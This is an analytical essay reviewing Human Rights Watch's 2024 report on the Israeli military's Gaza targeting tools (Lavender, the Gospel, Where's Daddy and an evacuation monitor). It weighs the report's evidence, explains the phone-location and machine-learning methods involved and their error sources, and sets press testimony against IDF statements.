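# Human Rights Watch's 2024 report on the Israeli military's digital targeting tools in Gaza

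## What Human Rights Watch published and on what evidence

On 10 September 2024 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (HRW) published a question-and-answer document about four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza. HRW uses "digital tool" for software that processes data to inform military decisions but does not itself fire a weapon. HRW argues that the tools use faulty data and inexact approximations, so Israeli forces that rely on them risk breaking international humanitarian law, which sets out how armed forces may fight and whom they must protect.

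What HRW calls the evacuation monitoring tool tracks mobile phones to show how fully people have left the parts of northern Gaza that the military ordered them to evacuate. Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and the military can use the score to label them as targets. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Where's Daddy alerts operators when someone the military has marked as a target enters a particular place, often the family home, so that forces can attack the person there.

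Human Rights Watch (HRW) began in 1978 as Helsinki Watch, which investigated rights abuses in countries that had signed the Helsinki Accords, especially those behind the Iron Curtain. According to HRW's *Who We Are*, it now has roughly 500 people, works in some 100 countries and refuses government funding. Its document on the digital tools is short by its standards, with a few thousand words organized under 14 questions. The first question introduces the tools, the next nine cover them one at a time, and two more cover the weaknesses of data-heavy systems in general. The last two are legal questions about whether the tools are autonomous weapons and how the laws of war apply to them.

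Human Rights Watch (HRW) issued a press release, *Gaza* (2024), the same day. HRW wrote both texts in its own name and quotes only one staff member, its senior surveillance researcher Zach Campbell, in the release. Before joining HRW, Campbell was an investigative journalist who covered border policing and police surveillance in Europe, according to his staff biography, Human Rights Watch's *Zach Campbell*.

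Human Rights Watch (HRW) wrote its technical and legal analysis of the digital tools from a desk. It did not start from a particular strike, find the survivors and work back to the software that might have played a part. HRW's *About Our Research* describes fieldwork as the core of its usual method. Researchers try to reach the place where an abuse happened, interview victims and witnesses in private, and compare several people's accounts of the same incident.

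### Decision support, autonomous weapons and three legal rules

The usual term in the legal and military literature for software of this kind is a decision-support system, which informs or recommends while a person decides. Under the definition Human Rights Watch uses, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets based on sensor processing rather than human inputs. If a program puts a name on a list and an officer then orders a strike on that person's house, the program is decision support, even if the list is bad. A munition that circles over a district and strikes whichever vehicle its sensor matches to a stored pattern is an autonomous weapon, because no person picked that vehicle.

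Human Rights Watch treats all four Israeli tools as data processing systems and says that a human makes each decision to attack. In its more loosely worded press release, it writes that the military uses the tools "to determine whether a person is a civilian or a combatant", which sounds as if the tools decide a person's status rather than advise on it. Calling the tools "decision support" does not show how much the human decides in practice.

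HRW bases its case mainly on two rules of international humanitarian law, distinction and the duty to take feasible precautions, and mentions a third, proportionality, only in passing. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects from military targets and to attack only military targets. The duty to take feasible precautions requires them to do what is practically possible to verify a target and reduce harm to civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage the attacker expects.

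### The reporting that came first

Journalists reported on the Israeli military's digital tools well before Human Rights Watch did. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led armed groups attacked southern Israel and Israel started bombing Gaza. On 13 October the Israeli military ordered everyone in northern Gaza, more than one million people, to move south within 24 hours. Three days later the New York Times described a system the military was using to monitor the evacuation through mobile phones. Human Rights Watch's account of the tool draws on this article and later ones in the Washington Post and the Guardian.

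The Post's reporting from that December, carried by Stars and Stripes (2023), describes a small control room on a base in Beersheba, where data analysts, lawyers and Arabic translators stood around an army officer. A colour-coded map above them purported to show where more than 2 million Gazans were sheltering, and the officer had phone numbers for tens of thousands of them. Israeli officers had shown journalists the system, so the public account of it began with what the military was willing to show.

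Much of the account of the other three tools comes from anonymous insiders. On 30 November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian online publication +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation that covered the Gospel. It draws on conversations with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, as well as Palestinian testimonies, data from Gaza and official statements. These sources said the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically, far faster than had been possible before. They also described "power targets": high-rises, universities, banks and other large civilian structures that the military reportedly attacked for the shock their destruction causes.

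The same two outlets published the next investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), on 3 April 2024. It disclosed Lavender and Where's Daddy for the first time. The article relies on testimony from six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and were directly involved in using AI to generate targets. They said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks, and that personnel treated its output "as if it were a human decision". If they are right, a person still approved each strike, but the approval may have been little more than a formality.

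For three of the four tools, the central press accounts come from the same two outlets and rely on anonymous sources. The accounts may still be accurate, since officers who worked with a secret system are about the best witnesses there could be, and they understandably withheld their names. But on these tools, HRW's document mostly repeats testimony that +972 Magazine had already published, so it is not a second, independent source for those claims.

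### What HRW had to go on

Human Rights Watch (HRW) lists its evidence as public statements by Israeli officials, media reports, interviews with experts and journalists, and previously unreported material from the Israeli military. The officials' statements include a 2023 presentation by an officer of Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division. The unreported material includes data that the military had apparently left by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website, where HRW found it in May 2024. HRW does not say how many experts and journalists it interviewed or who they were.

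Human Rights Watch says it also sent the Israeli military a letter with detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no answer when it published the report almost four months later. In its description of its methods, HRW says that it always attempts to contact those it accuses and that in many instances they refuse or do not reply. The military's silence is not evidence about the tools in either direction, but it meant that HRW published without hearing from the one party that could have corrected its technical inferences.

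These materials support some of Human Rights Watch's statements much more strongly than others. The organization usually indicates which, though a quick reader could miss it. It established some things itself. It says it confirmed that the military is using a tool that does what Where's Daddy reportedly does, but could not confirm any other specific technical detail. It does not explain how it confirmed this, so outsiders cannot check it.

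Other statements are inferences. HRW thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabeled learning, which trains software on some known members of a group and a large population whose status is unknown. HRW gives no source for this and concedes that there is less information about how the Gospel works than about Lavender, which it believes uses the same method.

A third group of statements comes from the press, and at least one of these changed in the retelling. Citing media reports, HRW writes that the Gospel identifies four categories of target, including tunnels, the family homes of suspected militants and power targets. Sources for +972 Magazine had used four very similar categories to roughly divide the targets that Israeli aircraft had struck in Gaza, not to describe what the Gospel produces.

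The largest gap in the evidence, which HRW acknowledges in both texts, is that it could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far the military combined them with other ways of gathering intelligence. Without knowing when and where the military used a tool, HRW cannot connect it to a given strike. The use of other intelligence matters just as much for the law, because an officer who checks Lavender's suggestion against an intercepted call and a recent surveillance image is using Lavender quite differently from an officer who acts on the score alone.

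This is why HRW words its claims about harm carefully. It says the tools "may be" increasing the risk to civilians, and Campbell says they "could be" resulting in unlawful killing. In its press release, HRW calls its information incomplete and asks for impartial investigations into whether, and to what extent, the tools have unlawfully contributed to the loss of life and property.

HRW is less consistent about the quality of the data. In the introduction to the question-and-answer document, it "found that" the four tools "use faulty data and inexact approximations to inform military actions". In the press release, it found that they "appear to rely on" such data. A few lines later in the release, Campbell states without qualification that the military is "using incomplete data, flawed calculations, and tools not fit for purpose".

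The weaker wording, "appear to rely on", fits the evidence better. HRW never had access to the tools, and it writes that without access to Lavender it is impossible to know fully which data points raise a person's score. It could still judge whether the kinds of data and method that the tools reportedly use are good enough for the job. It had a stronger basis for judging mobile phone location, whose limits are a general property of the technology, than for judging algorithms it knew from a presentation, a book and press reports, but "found that" is too strong for either. Even with the phone tools, HRW could confirm what Where's Daddy does but no other technical detail, and it could not definitively confirm the origin or use of the evacuation data it had found online.

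### The casualty figures

As context for its analysis, Human Rights Watch cited the Gaza Health Ministry's figures in September 2024 of over 40,000 people killed and 94,000 injured. *Gaza death toll surges to 74,812 since onset of Israeli aggression* (2026), a report by the Palestinian news agency WAFA, gives 74,812 killed and 176,423 injured as of 5 December 2026. It puts the number killed since the October 2025 ceasefire at 1,739.

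WAFA attributes its numbers only to "medical sources", but they are in line with what the Gaza health authorities were reporting a few months earlier. In *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, a Reuters story from September, Balmer (2026) cites those authorities for a toll of more than 73,000. Balmer also reports that Hamas killed around 1,200 people in Israel in October 2023.

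In its November 2023 investigation, +972 Magazine noted that the Gaza Health Ministry gave no separate figure for fighters among the dead, so its death toll is not a count of civilians. The magazine also reported that the ministry's totals did not then differ significantly from Israeli estimates. None of these totals shows how many people died in strikes informed by any of the four tools.

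## The tools that use phone location: evacuation monitoring and Where's Daddy

Two of the four tools use mobile phone location. The evacuation monitor counts the phones in a district, and Where's Daddy follows a single person's phone. An error of a few hundred metres has a limited effect on a district count, but it is too large to show which house a man is in. HRW's complaint that phone location is too inaccurate is therefore much stronger against Where's Daddy. The evacuation monitor's bigger weakness is that it misses every phone that is switched off.

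### How the evacuation monitor works

The process starts with phone signals. According to press reports collected by Human Rights Watch, the military was tracking more than one million phones in October 2023. Gaza's telecommunications ministry had counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, so this was almost every phone in the territory. But Gaza had about 2.2 million people, roughly two for every phone, so counting phones gives only an indirect estimate of the number of people.

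Software then estimates where each phone is, using cell towers and other surveillance data. The military has divided Gaza into 620 blocks, and the map colours each one by the share of its residents who have left. It also labels hospitals, mosques and shelters. According to The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023), green on the control-room map in Beersheba marked places where up to 75 percent of residents had fled, and blue marked places in the south that were sheltering up to three times their normal population. A green block that normally housed 5,000 people could therefore still hold 1,250 or more.

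Officers told journalists that they used this information to decide what actions the military could take in a given place and what types of weapons it could use there. If a block looks nearly empty, a commander can consider weapons that would be plainly excessive if it were full. An unnamed military source in JNS's *IDF prepares for next stages of unprecedented Gaza evacuation effort* said that ground, air and naval units all receive the real-time figures on departures.

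If the tool shows that 3,000 people are still in a district, a commander can protect them by holding fire or sending another warning. The military cited the system as proof that it was meeting its legal duty to minimise civilian casualties. But the tool only helps protect civilians if its count is roughly right or too high.

### Locating phones and counting people

Cell tower triangulation estimates a phone's location from the towers it can connect to. A connection to one tower shows only that the phone is somewhere in the tower's coverage area. The network can narrow this down by estimating the phone's distance from the tower, using the signal's strength or travel time. One distance puts the phone on a circle around the tower. A distance from a second tower leaves the two points where the circles cross, and a distance from a third shows which point is correct. In practice each circle is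 a thick ring, because walls weaken signals and buildings reflect them along longer paths. The rings overlap in an area that may contain many buildings.

Human Rights Watch gives no figure for the error, which varies a lot with the network and the terrain. The timing method in GSM, the second-generation mobile standard, indicates its scale. A GSM network measures a signal's round trip in steps of about 3.7 microseconds. A radio wave travels 1.1 kilometres in that time, so the one-way distance is measured in steps of about 550 metres. Dividing Gaza's roughly 365 square kilometres by the number of blocks gives an average block about the size of a square 770 metres on a side.

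Errors of that size would often place a phone in the neighbouring block. Many of these errors cancel out, since phones are misplaced in both directions, but not where a full block borders an empty one. There, phones in the full block are counted in the empty one, and hardly any are miscounted the other way. Damage to the network makes the errors larger, because when a tower goes down, phones connect to more distant towers and the network has fewer distances to compare.

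A phone with a dead battery does not show up at all, so a simple count would wrongly include its owner among those who have left. Human Rights Watch says the lack of electricity makes triangulation less accurate, but a missing phone is a different problem from a phone shown in the wrong place.

On 11 October 2023, two days before the evacuation order, Israel's then energy minister, Israel Katz, said that the local power station had collapsed and that Gaza had no electricity, according to Human Rights Watch's November 2024 report on displacement. The Washington Post's reporting also shows how fragile the data was. Officers were working under the coloured map in Beersheba on Monday 4 December, and that evening a near-total communications blackout hit Gaza. Limited service returned on Tuesday, but few people had electricity to charge their phones.

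The tool can undercount the people who remain in an area if some of their phones are uncharged or disconnected. Suppose a block has 5,000 residents and 2,400 phones, about the same ratio as in Gaza as a whole, and the tool still detects 400 of the phones after an evacuation order. That is 17 percent of the phones, so the tool estimates that 17 percent of residents, or about 830 people, remain. But if only 40 percent of the remaining residents' phones are charged and connected, the 400 detected phones represent 1,000, or 42 percent of the original number. About 2,080 people are then still there, 1,250 more than the tool estimated.

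The true number of people is the tool's estimate divided by the share of phones still working. If 40 percent work, the block holds two and a half times as many people as the map shows, and if 20 percent work, five times as many. This assumes that people who stay own phones at the same rate as people who leave, which is doubtful. Many of those who stay cannot travel because of disability, age or illness, and if they own fewer phones than their neighbours, the undercount is larger.

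The military could correct for some of this by measuring how many phones have gone silent in blocks outside the evacuation area and scaling up its count accordingly, or by checking the count against aerial images. The University of Oxford's *New study uses digital data to monitor unprecedented population displacement in Gaza* describes how Edith Darin, Ridhi Kashyap and Douglas Leasure estimated displacement by combining daily figures from Facebook's marketing system with demographic estimates, satellite imagery, and records of fighting and evacuation orders. Human Rights Watch accepts that the evacuation monitor may also use other sources, but nothing public shows whether it corrects for silent phones.

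### The data on the evacuation website

By early December 2023 the military had also published an online interactive map in Arabic to show residents which zones to evacuate. According to MPR News' *Israel's map and evacuation messages for Gaza are adding to the chaos* (2023), the military made the map because the Biden administration insisted that Israel minimise civilian casualties, and it was hard to navigate. People needed internet access to use it, which most rarely had.

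The data Human Rights Watch found in the website's source code in May 2024 appeared to be operational. For each of the 620 blocks, it included population figures, a breakdown of the population, information about civilian movements and the Israeli military's presence, a running total of attacks, and the surnames of the largest extended families. The population figures were consistent with ten-year-old census data.

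HRW dated the data to mid-November 2023 by mapping its entries on military presence, which matched the front lines after Israeli troops had taken most of the north but before they moved into Khan Younis in the south. The data was about six months old when HRW found it. HRW could not confirm its origin or use, but said it resembled journalists' descriptions of the evacuation monitor and also seemed to relate to planning operations and projecting civilian harm. HRW notified the Privacy Protection Authority, Israel's data protection regulator, that the information was online.

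This data is the most original evidence in HRW's document, and the only evidence on the evacuation monitor that did not come through journalists. The military had put population figures and attack totals side by side for every block. A running total of attacks is useful to a military planner but not to residents looking for a safe area. HRW lists no phone records among the data, so it does not show how the military turned phone signals into population estimates.

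If those estimates started from the census figures, the census added another error. Suppose 6,000 people were living in the invented block when the war began, rather than the 5,000 in the old census. Every estimate based on the census would then be a sixth too low, even if every phone were charged. An old census also leaves out displaced people who have since moved into a block.

### The privacy argument

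Human Rights Watch questions the accuracy of the surveillance and also objects to the surveillance itself. Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty to which Israel is a party, protects people from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy. The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the treaty, has held that any interference must be necessary in the circumstances and proportional to its purpose. Human Rights Watch argues that governments owe this duty to people regardless of nationality or location, and that Israel had obligations in Gaza as an occupying power before the war. It concludes that Israel obtained and stored data from Gaza in ways that appear to violate the right to privacy.

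HRW concedes that once fighting starts, the laws of war are the controlling law and may change what counts as arbitrary or unlawful interference. Tracking phones to find out whether civilians have left a battlefield is much easier to justify than tracking the same people in peacetime, because an attacker has a duty to find out who is there. HRW does not apply the test of necessity and proportionality to each tool. Its argument is strongest on the data Israel collected before October 2023 and on the publication of family names, which served no military purpose.

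Israel has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its own territory, a position the International Court of Justice rejected in its 2004 opinion on the West Bank barrier. HRW's two complaints also partly conflict, because the military would need more surveillance to count civilians more accurately, such as more current records of where people live and more frequent images of their streets. HRW does not discuss how much more surveillance it would accept in return for a more accurate count.

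### Areas marked green while people remained

In 2024 Human Rights Watch warned that the evacuation monitor might lead commanders to believe, wrongly, that few or no civilians were in an area. In early June 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty* reported that this was happening. Two intelligence sources said that the army was bombing homes and killing families while recording internally that the homes were empty or nearly empty. In the army's evacuation tables, "green" now meant that between 0 and 20 percent of the population remained. One source said that the whole area of Khan Younis he was dealing with was marked green, "and it clearly wasn't". The invented block above would also have been marked green, because the map showed 17 percent of its residents remaining when the true figure was 42 percent.

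The sources also described a step that HRW had not known about. After estimating how many people have left an area, the software applies that rate to each house. If it estimates that 80 percent of residents have gone, it cuts the expected casualties in every house by 80 percent, so a house where ten people lived before the war counts as holding two. The sources said the army often does this without looking at the house in any detail.

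This would mislead even if the rate for the area were right, because families mostly leave or stay together. If eight out of ten households have left, most houses are empty and the rest are still full, so an estimate of two people per house is correct on average but wrong for nearly every house. The error is largest for the houses most likely to contain a target, since a man who has stayed has often stayed with his family. Marta Bo, an international law researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told +972 Magazine that using such imprecise statistics to estimate civilian harm could violate the duty to take precautions.

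The magazine also described a strike on a home in Khan Younis in late May 2025 that killed nine of the ten children of a doctor, Alaa Al-Najjar, and fatally wounded her husband. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. The article does not show that the software's estimate played a part in the strike. Its evidence about the software comes from two anonymous sources, and the magazine had already supplied much of what HRW knew. But the sources were describing tables they had seen themselves, and the error they reported is what one would expect from counting phones in a place without electricity. They also went further than HRW by saying the army knew the estimates were wrong.

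The army had not commented when the article appeared. It addressed evacuated areas in October 2026, in a rebuttal of *NAZA*, a documentary built on interviews with Israeli soldiers. Under the army directives quoted in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026), officers may not treat an evacuation warning as authorisation for strikes "while disregarding civilians who remain". This answers the charge that the army treats everyone who stays behind as a legitimate target, but not the charge about the civilian counts, because an officer can obey the directive, look up how many civilians remain in a house, and get a figure that is far too low.

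Another part of the military's rebuttal comes closer to answering the criticism. According to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), the military said that an interviewee might remember a general, preliminary estimate of the civilians in an area without accounting for precautions decided later. If officers do check each house at that later stage, the crude estimate may do little harm, but the two sources in 2025 said that officers often did not. Counts of the dead after each strike would show who is right, but the sources said that the army does not assess how many civilians it has killed, while the military says that it assesses unintended civilian harm and has reviewed hundreds of incidents.

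### How Where's Daddy works

Where's Daddy alerts operators when a phone they believe belongs to a marked man enters a place where they expect him to go, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the tool does this, but not how it locates phones.

The alert can be false for two reasons. The tool may place the phone in the house when it is down the street, or the location may be right but someone else has the phone. HRW points out that people in a war zone change numbers and devices, often suddenly, and a phone can easily pass to a brother or a son. Because the operator has chosen the house in advance, either error can lead to a strike on the family home while the man is somewhere else. The errors also add up. If, hypothetically, the location is right nine times out of ten, the right man has the phone nine times out of ten, and the errors are unrelated, he is at home for only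 81 of every 100 alerts, and some of those 81 men will have left by the time the bomb lands.

Human Rights Watch argues that neither cell tower location nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough on its own for precision attacks. This is clearly right for cell towers. A location accurate to within 250 metres covers about 0.2 square kilometres, which would hold about 1,200 people at Gaza's average pre-war density. The claim is too strong for GPS, because a phone's GPS is usually accurate to within several metres under an open sky. That is often enough to pick out a building, although GPS is less accurate indoors and between tall buildings. But even a perfect GPS reading does not identify the person carrying the phone.

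The military's general answer is that it does not depend on any one source. In *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, the IDF (2024, last updated October 2026) lists satellite and aerial imagery, intercepted communications, human informants, enemy documents and other material, and says its procedures require an individual assessment of every strike. HRW's claim is only about phone data used by itself, so both could be right. However, the statement names the Gospel and Lavender but neither of the phone tools. The sources it lists are for deciding whether a person or an object is a military target, and even good evidence that a man commands a Hamas company does not show that he is at home.

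The checks that officers make between the alert and the strike are therefore important. One source told +972 Magazine in 2025 that many recent attacks had killed only civilians. Several sources attributed such "misses" to policies that allowed strikes without thorough checks, such as verifying in real time that the target was in the building. +972 Magazine's *'NAZA'* (2026), written by the directors of *NAZA*, likewise says that in many cases the target was not there at all. The directors interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, but do not say how many such cases there were or how many began with a false alert from a phone.

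### Hacked phones

The 2026 testimony also suggests that the military had better information than cell towers could provide. Balmer reported from the Venice premiere that officers in the film described a targeting system that used data from thousands of hacked phones. They said the words "daddy's home" on a child's phone were enough for the military to launch an airstrike. The Irish Times' article about what the officers told one of the film's directors, *‘You hack her phone, then you kill her’* (2026), also mentions hacking in its headline. Balmer does not name the tool, so it is unclear whether these officers were describing Where's Daddy or a similar system.

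If their account is accurate, it weakens HRW's technical objection. A microphone inside the house and a child saying that her father has come in are much better evidence that he is there than his phone's location, and they hold up even if that location is wrong or someone has borrowed the phone. Whoever is listening also learns that there is a child in the house. One officer told the film's directors that hundreds of times he knew in real time that a family was at home living as usual, with a man talking to his wife or a baby crying, and then approved the strike.

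## The tools that recommend targets: Lavender and the Gospel

Where's Daddy tracks the phone of a man whom the military has already marked as a target. Lavender helps the military decide which people to mark, and the Gospel helps it decide which buildings to mark. If Lavender gives a civilian a high score and nobody catches the mistake, accurate phone tracking makes him more likely to be killed.

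### How Lavender scores people

Human Rights Watch describes Lavender as machine-learning software, which finds patterns in data without a programmer specifying them. It uses surveillance data to score Gaza's residents, and officers set the score above which the military can mark someone as a target. According to Abraham's sources, the scores run from 1 to 100 and almost everyone in Gaza has one.

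HRW pieced together the technical details from a talk and a book. In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, whom the Israeli press named only as Colonel Yoav, spoke at Tel Aviv University. He described a tool "for finding new terrorists" that his unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said the system starts from a list of people the military has already incriminated and finds other dangerous people within seconds, a job that once took hundreds of investigators weeks. The Jerusalem Post quotes him as saying that the unit takes the original groups, works out their close circle of personal connections, calculates relevant features and ranks people. He said officers then choose the threshold, and he stressed that humans make the final decisions.

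HRW infers that the colonel was describing either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. This is reasonable, because officers who used Lavender later described the same process to Abraham. But the colonel was talking about a much smaller operation. He said new digital methods had helped produce 200 new targets in about ten days of fighting in 2021, and that his unit had updated the system about 150 times during the fighting. Software that can suggest 200 names while a team constantly adjusts it may not be good enough to suggest tens of thousands.

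In 2021, Yossi Sariel, the head of Unit 8200, published the book *The Human-Machine Team* under a pen name. It describes a "target machine" that rates people on hundreds or thousands of traits, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing addresses often. People choose the traits at first, and the software later finds others by itself. Sariel does not mention Lavender, so his list is evidence of what he thought would be useful, not of what Lavender uses.

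Some of these traits are much weaker evidence in wartime. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that before the war 30 percent of armed group members changed phones every few months and 5 percent of other people did. The habit would be six times as common among members. If 60 percent of members and 50 percent of everyone else change phones during the war, the habit is only 1.2 times as common among members and almost useless as evidence. Software that still gave it its pre-war weight would raise the scores of half the civilian population. The military could retrain the software only if it had reliable new examples.

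### Positive-unlabeled learning

Human Rights Watch says that the colonel's tool uses positive-unlabeled learning. Engineers usually train a classifier on confirmed examples of both groups, here members and non-members. An army has a list of people it believes are members, but it rarely has a list of people it has confirmed are not. Positive-unlabeled learning gets around this by training software to tell the people on the list from everyone else. The standard formula for interpreting the result is:

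P(labelled | x) = c × P(member | x)

Here x is all the data on a person. P(labelled | x) is the probability that someone with those traits is on the military's list, which the software can learn from the data. P(member | x) is the probability that such a person is a member, which officers want to know. The constant c is the share of all members who are on the list. If the list includes 6,000 of 30,000 members, c is 0.2, so someone with a 10 percent chance of being on the list has a 50 percent chance of being a member.

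The formula works only if the listed members are a random sample of all members, which is doubtful here. A senior officer identified as B. told Abraham that "we didn't know who the junior operatives were" because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war. The list therefore probably contained too many commanders and other people whom Israeli intelligence had considered important or found easy to follow.

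If the military's list of known members is skewed, the software can rank people in the wrong order. Suppose the list includes half of the members who make many calls, as commanders might, but only one in 20 of those who make few. Suppose also that 40 percent of people with one busy calling pattern are members, compared with 80 percent of people with one quiet pattern. The chance of being on the list is then 20 percent for the busy callers and 4 percent for the quiet ones, so the software ranks the busy callers far higher, although they are only half as likely to be members. Officers cannot fix this by moving the threshold, because that does not change the ranking.

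The formula also requires everyone on the list to be a real member. A source who had worked with Lavender's data science team told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained this way can treat a rescue worker's pattern of calls as a sign of membership and flag other civilians with similar patterns.

HRW raised the same danger more generally. It noted that Israel has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and warned that training a tool on similarly broad definitions could lead to attacks on civilians. The source's account is more direct evidence because it concerns Lavender's own training data. Abraham had published that account five months earlier, but HRW did not mention it.

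HRW also mistakenly calls the unlabelled data "negative", which would mean that everyone missing from the list is a non-member. The unlabelled group contains both non-members and members whom the military has not identified, and the method is designed to handle that mixture. HRW's claim that the process relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork" is too strong, because the method can give good estimates when its assumptions hold. A better objection is that those assumptions probably do not hold in Gaza.

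### How many civilians a tool can flag

Even a tool that rarely mistakes civilians for fighters can flag many civilians, because civilians far outnumber fighters. In a hypothetical population of 500,000 people, 30,000 belong to an armed group, and the tool correctly flags 27,000 of them. If it wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 470,000, it adds 4,700 civilians, or 15 percent of everyone it flags. If it wrongly flags 3 percent, it adds 14,100 civilians, or 34 percent of those flagged.

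Lowering the threshold catches more of the missing members but also more civilians. B. told Abraham that on days when the officers ran out of targets, they attacked at a lower threshold because their superiors kept demanding more targets. He also said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag civil defence workers and police officers.

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The staff found that about 10 percent had been wrongly selected, and the army then approved Lavender's sweeping use. In the invented population, a tool could match that error rate only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 0.6 percent of civilians.

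With a sample of 300 people, sampling error would leave the true figure between about 87 and 93 percent. The uncertainty about what the staff counted as correct is a bigger problem. Abraham writes that they tested for "affiliation with Hamas", which is broader than membership of its military wing, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government. The result also applies only to the threshold in use at the time. B. said that Lavender marked 37,000 people at its peak, and that the number depended on where the military set the threshold. A 10 percent error rate would mean that 3,700 of them were marked wrongly, but the rate was probably higher when the threshold was low enough to mark 37,000 people.

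### The Gospel

The Gospel lists structures instead of people. According to Human Rights Watch, these include militants' family homes, "power targets", and military sites such as tunnels.

According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, the Israeli air force ran out of known targets after a few weeks in earlier conflicts. In 2019 the government therefore announced a targeting directorate, with hundreds of soldiers and analysts, to build up a bank of targets before the next war. The military says it first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Washington Post investigation, reports that the tool could quickly generate hundreds of additional targets.

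HRW's guess that the Gospel also uses positive-unlabeled learning is plausible for military sites, because engineers could use known rocket stores and tunnel entrances as the labelled examples. It fits the other categories less well. A militant's family home is listed because of who lives there, so if the military is wrong about the man, it is also wrong to list the house. A tower block that the military wants to destroy for its shock value need not resemble a known military site. HRW's argument does not depend on this guess, because a wrong suggestion is dangerous whatever method produced it.

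### Bias, speed and scrutiny

Human Rights Watch also argues that if either tool's data is inaccurate, dated or unrepresentative, its results will be too, and that software can reproduce the prejudices of its makers and their society. People may also trust a machine's output too much, even against contrary evidence. HRW says this tendency, called automation bias, is more likely under pressure to produce many targets quickly. It cites a warning from the International Committee of the Red Cross that faster operations can leave too little time to examine the intelligence. Israeli officers have said publicly that these tools generate as many targets in days as the military used to generate in a year.

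The testimony about Lavender only partly fits the idea of automation bias. An analyst with automation bias intends to check the machine but trusts it too easily. Abraham's sources said the army had decided to drop most of the checks. One said the protocol was to go ahead "even if you don't know for sure that the machine is right", because the results were statistically good enough. Teaching analysts to be more sceptical would not help much if they were ordered to accept the output.

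The speed of the reviews was also partly a choice. At the 20 seconds per person that B. reported, reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours of work. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could spend an hour on each person and finish in about 46 days. Another source defended the short checks by saying that junior militants were not worth the time.

B. defended the software by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. HRW does not compare the tools with analysts working without them, so it cannot show that the software made individual decisions less accurate. But even a more accurate tool can make more mistakes if it marks more people. If analysts marked 200 people and were wrong about 20 percent, they would wrongly mark 40, while a tool that marked 37,000 and was wrong about 10 percent would wrongly mark 3,700.

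HRW overstates how opaque Lavender is. It says that Lavender's criteria and data are "technically impossible to scrutinize", and that machine-learning systems by design do not allow scrutiny. Some of these systems add up weighted traits, so an analyst can see how much each trait contributed to a score. With more complicated systems, an analyst can change one trait at a time and see how the score changes. The public does not know which kind Lavender is. In either case, the military can estimate the error rate by investigating a sample of the people Lavender flags, as it reportedly did. An analyst can also read the underlying intelligence directly. Abraham's sources said that the army did not require them to do this, but they did not say that they were unable to.

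IEMed (2025), a yearbook article from the European Institute of the Mediterranean, takes the better position that the risks depend on how militaries train, test and use such systems. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly accepts that machine learning could in theory help analysts make much more accurate decisions, but it finds no indication that the Israeli military had a process for correcting the model while using it.

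HRW would be right to say that outsiders cannot scrutinise Lavender and that a low average error rate is not enough. Knowing that one in ten people on a list was put there by mistake does not help an officer decide whether a particular man was.

### Two accounts of human review

Abraham's sources and the Israeli military disagree about how carefully people check what the tools produce. The sources said the army told them to treat Lavender's output almost as an order once it had approved the tool's sweeping use. For junior militants, the only remaining check on identity was that the target was a man, since Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. An officer could do this check by listening to a voice, so it might reveal that a militant's wife was using his phone, but not that his son was. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day.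 Fortune (2024) repeated the allegations but could not verify them.

The military answers most fully in its paper on data technologies, which it published on 18 June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026.

| | Officers quoted by Abraham | The IDF's paper |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that rates almost everyone in Gaza | A database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence |
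| What the output means | Close to an order to treat someone as a militant | Information for an analyst, never the sole basis for a target |
| What people check | That the target is a man, in about 20 seconds | Whether the target meets the legal definition, with approval by a second officer |
| Errors | About 10 percent of the people marked | The tools reduce the risk of error, but the military gives no rate |
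| Expected civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 allowed for each junior operative | A separate assessment for every strike |

The Israeli military says that the Gospel only suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine. It says the analyst must consider the basis for each suggestion independently, and that an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.

In much of this disagreement, the military is describing what its procedures require, while the officers are describing what they did. Both accounts could be accurate if officers ignored the procedures or the army relaxed them. The military could support its case by publishing the share of Lavender's suggestions that analysts rejected. If the sample check was right, careful analysts should have rejected about one in ten.

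The two sides also disagree about what Lavender is. In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF said that it uses no artificial intelligence system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This is hard to reconcile with Colonel Yoav's statement in his talk that his unit was operating a system to find dangerous people. The denial could still be true if the military had since stopped using that system. Calling Lavender a database does not resolve the disagreement, because a database can hold scores.

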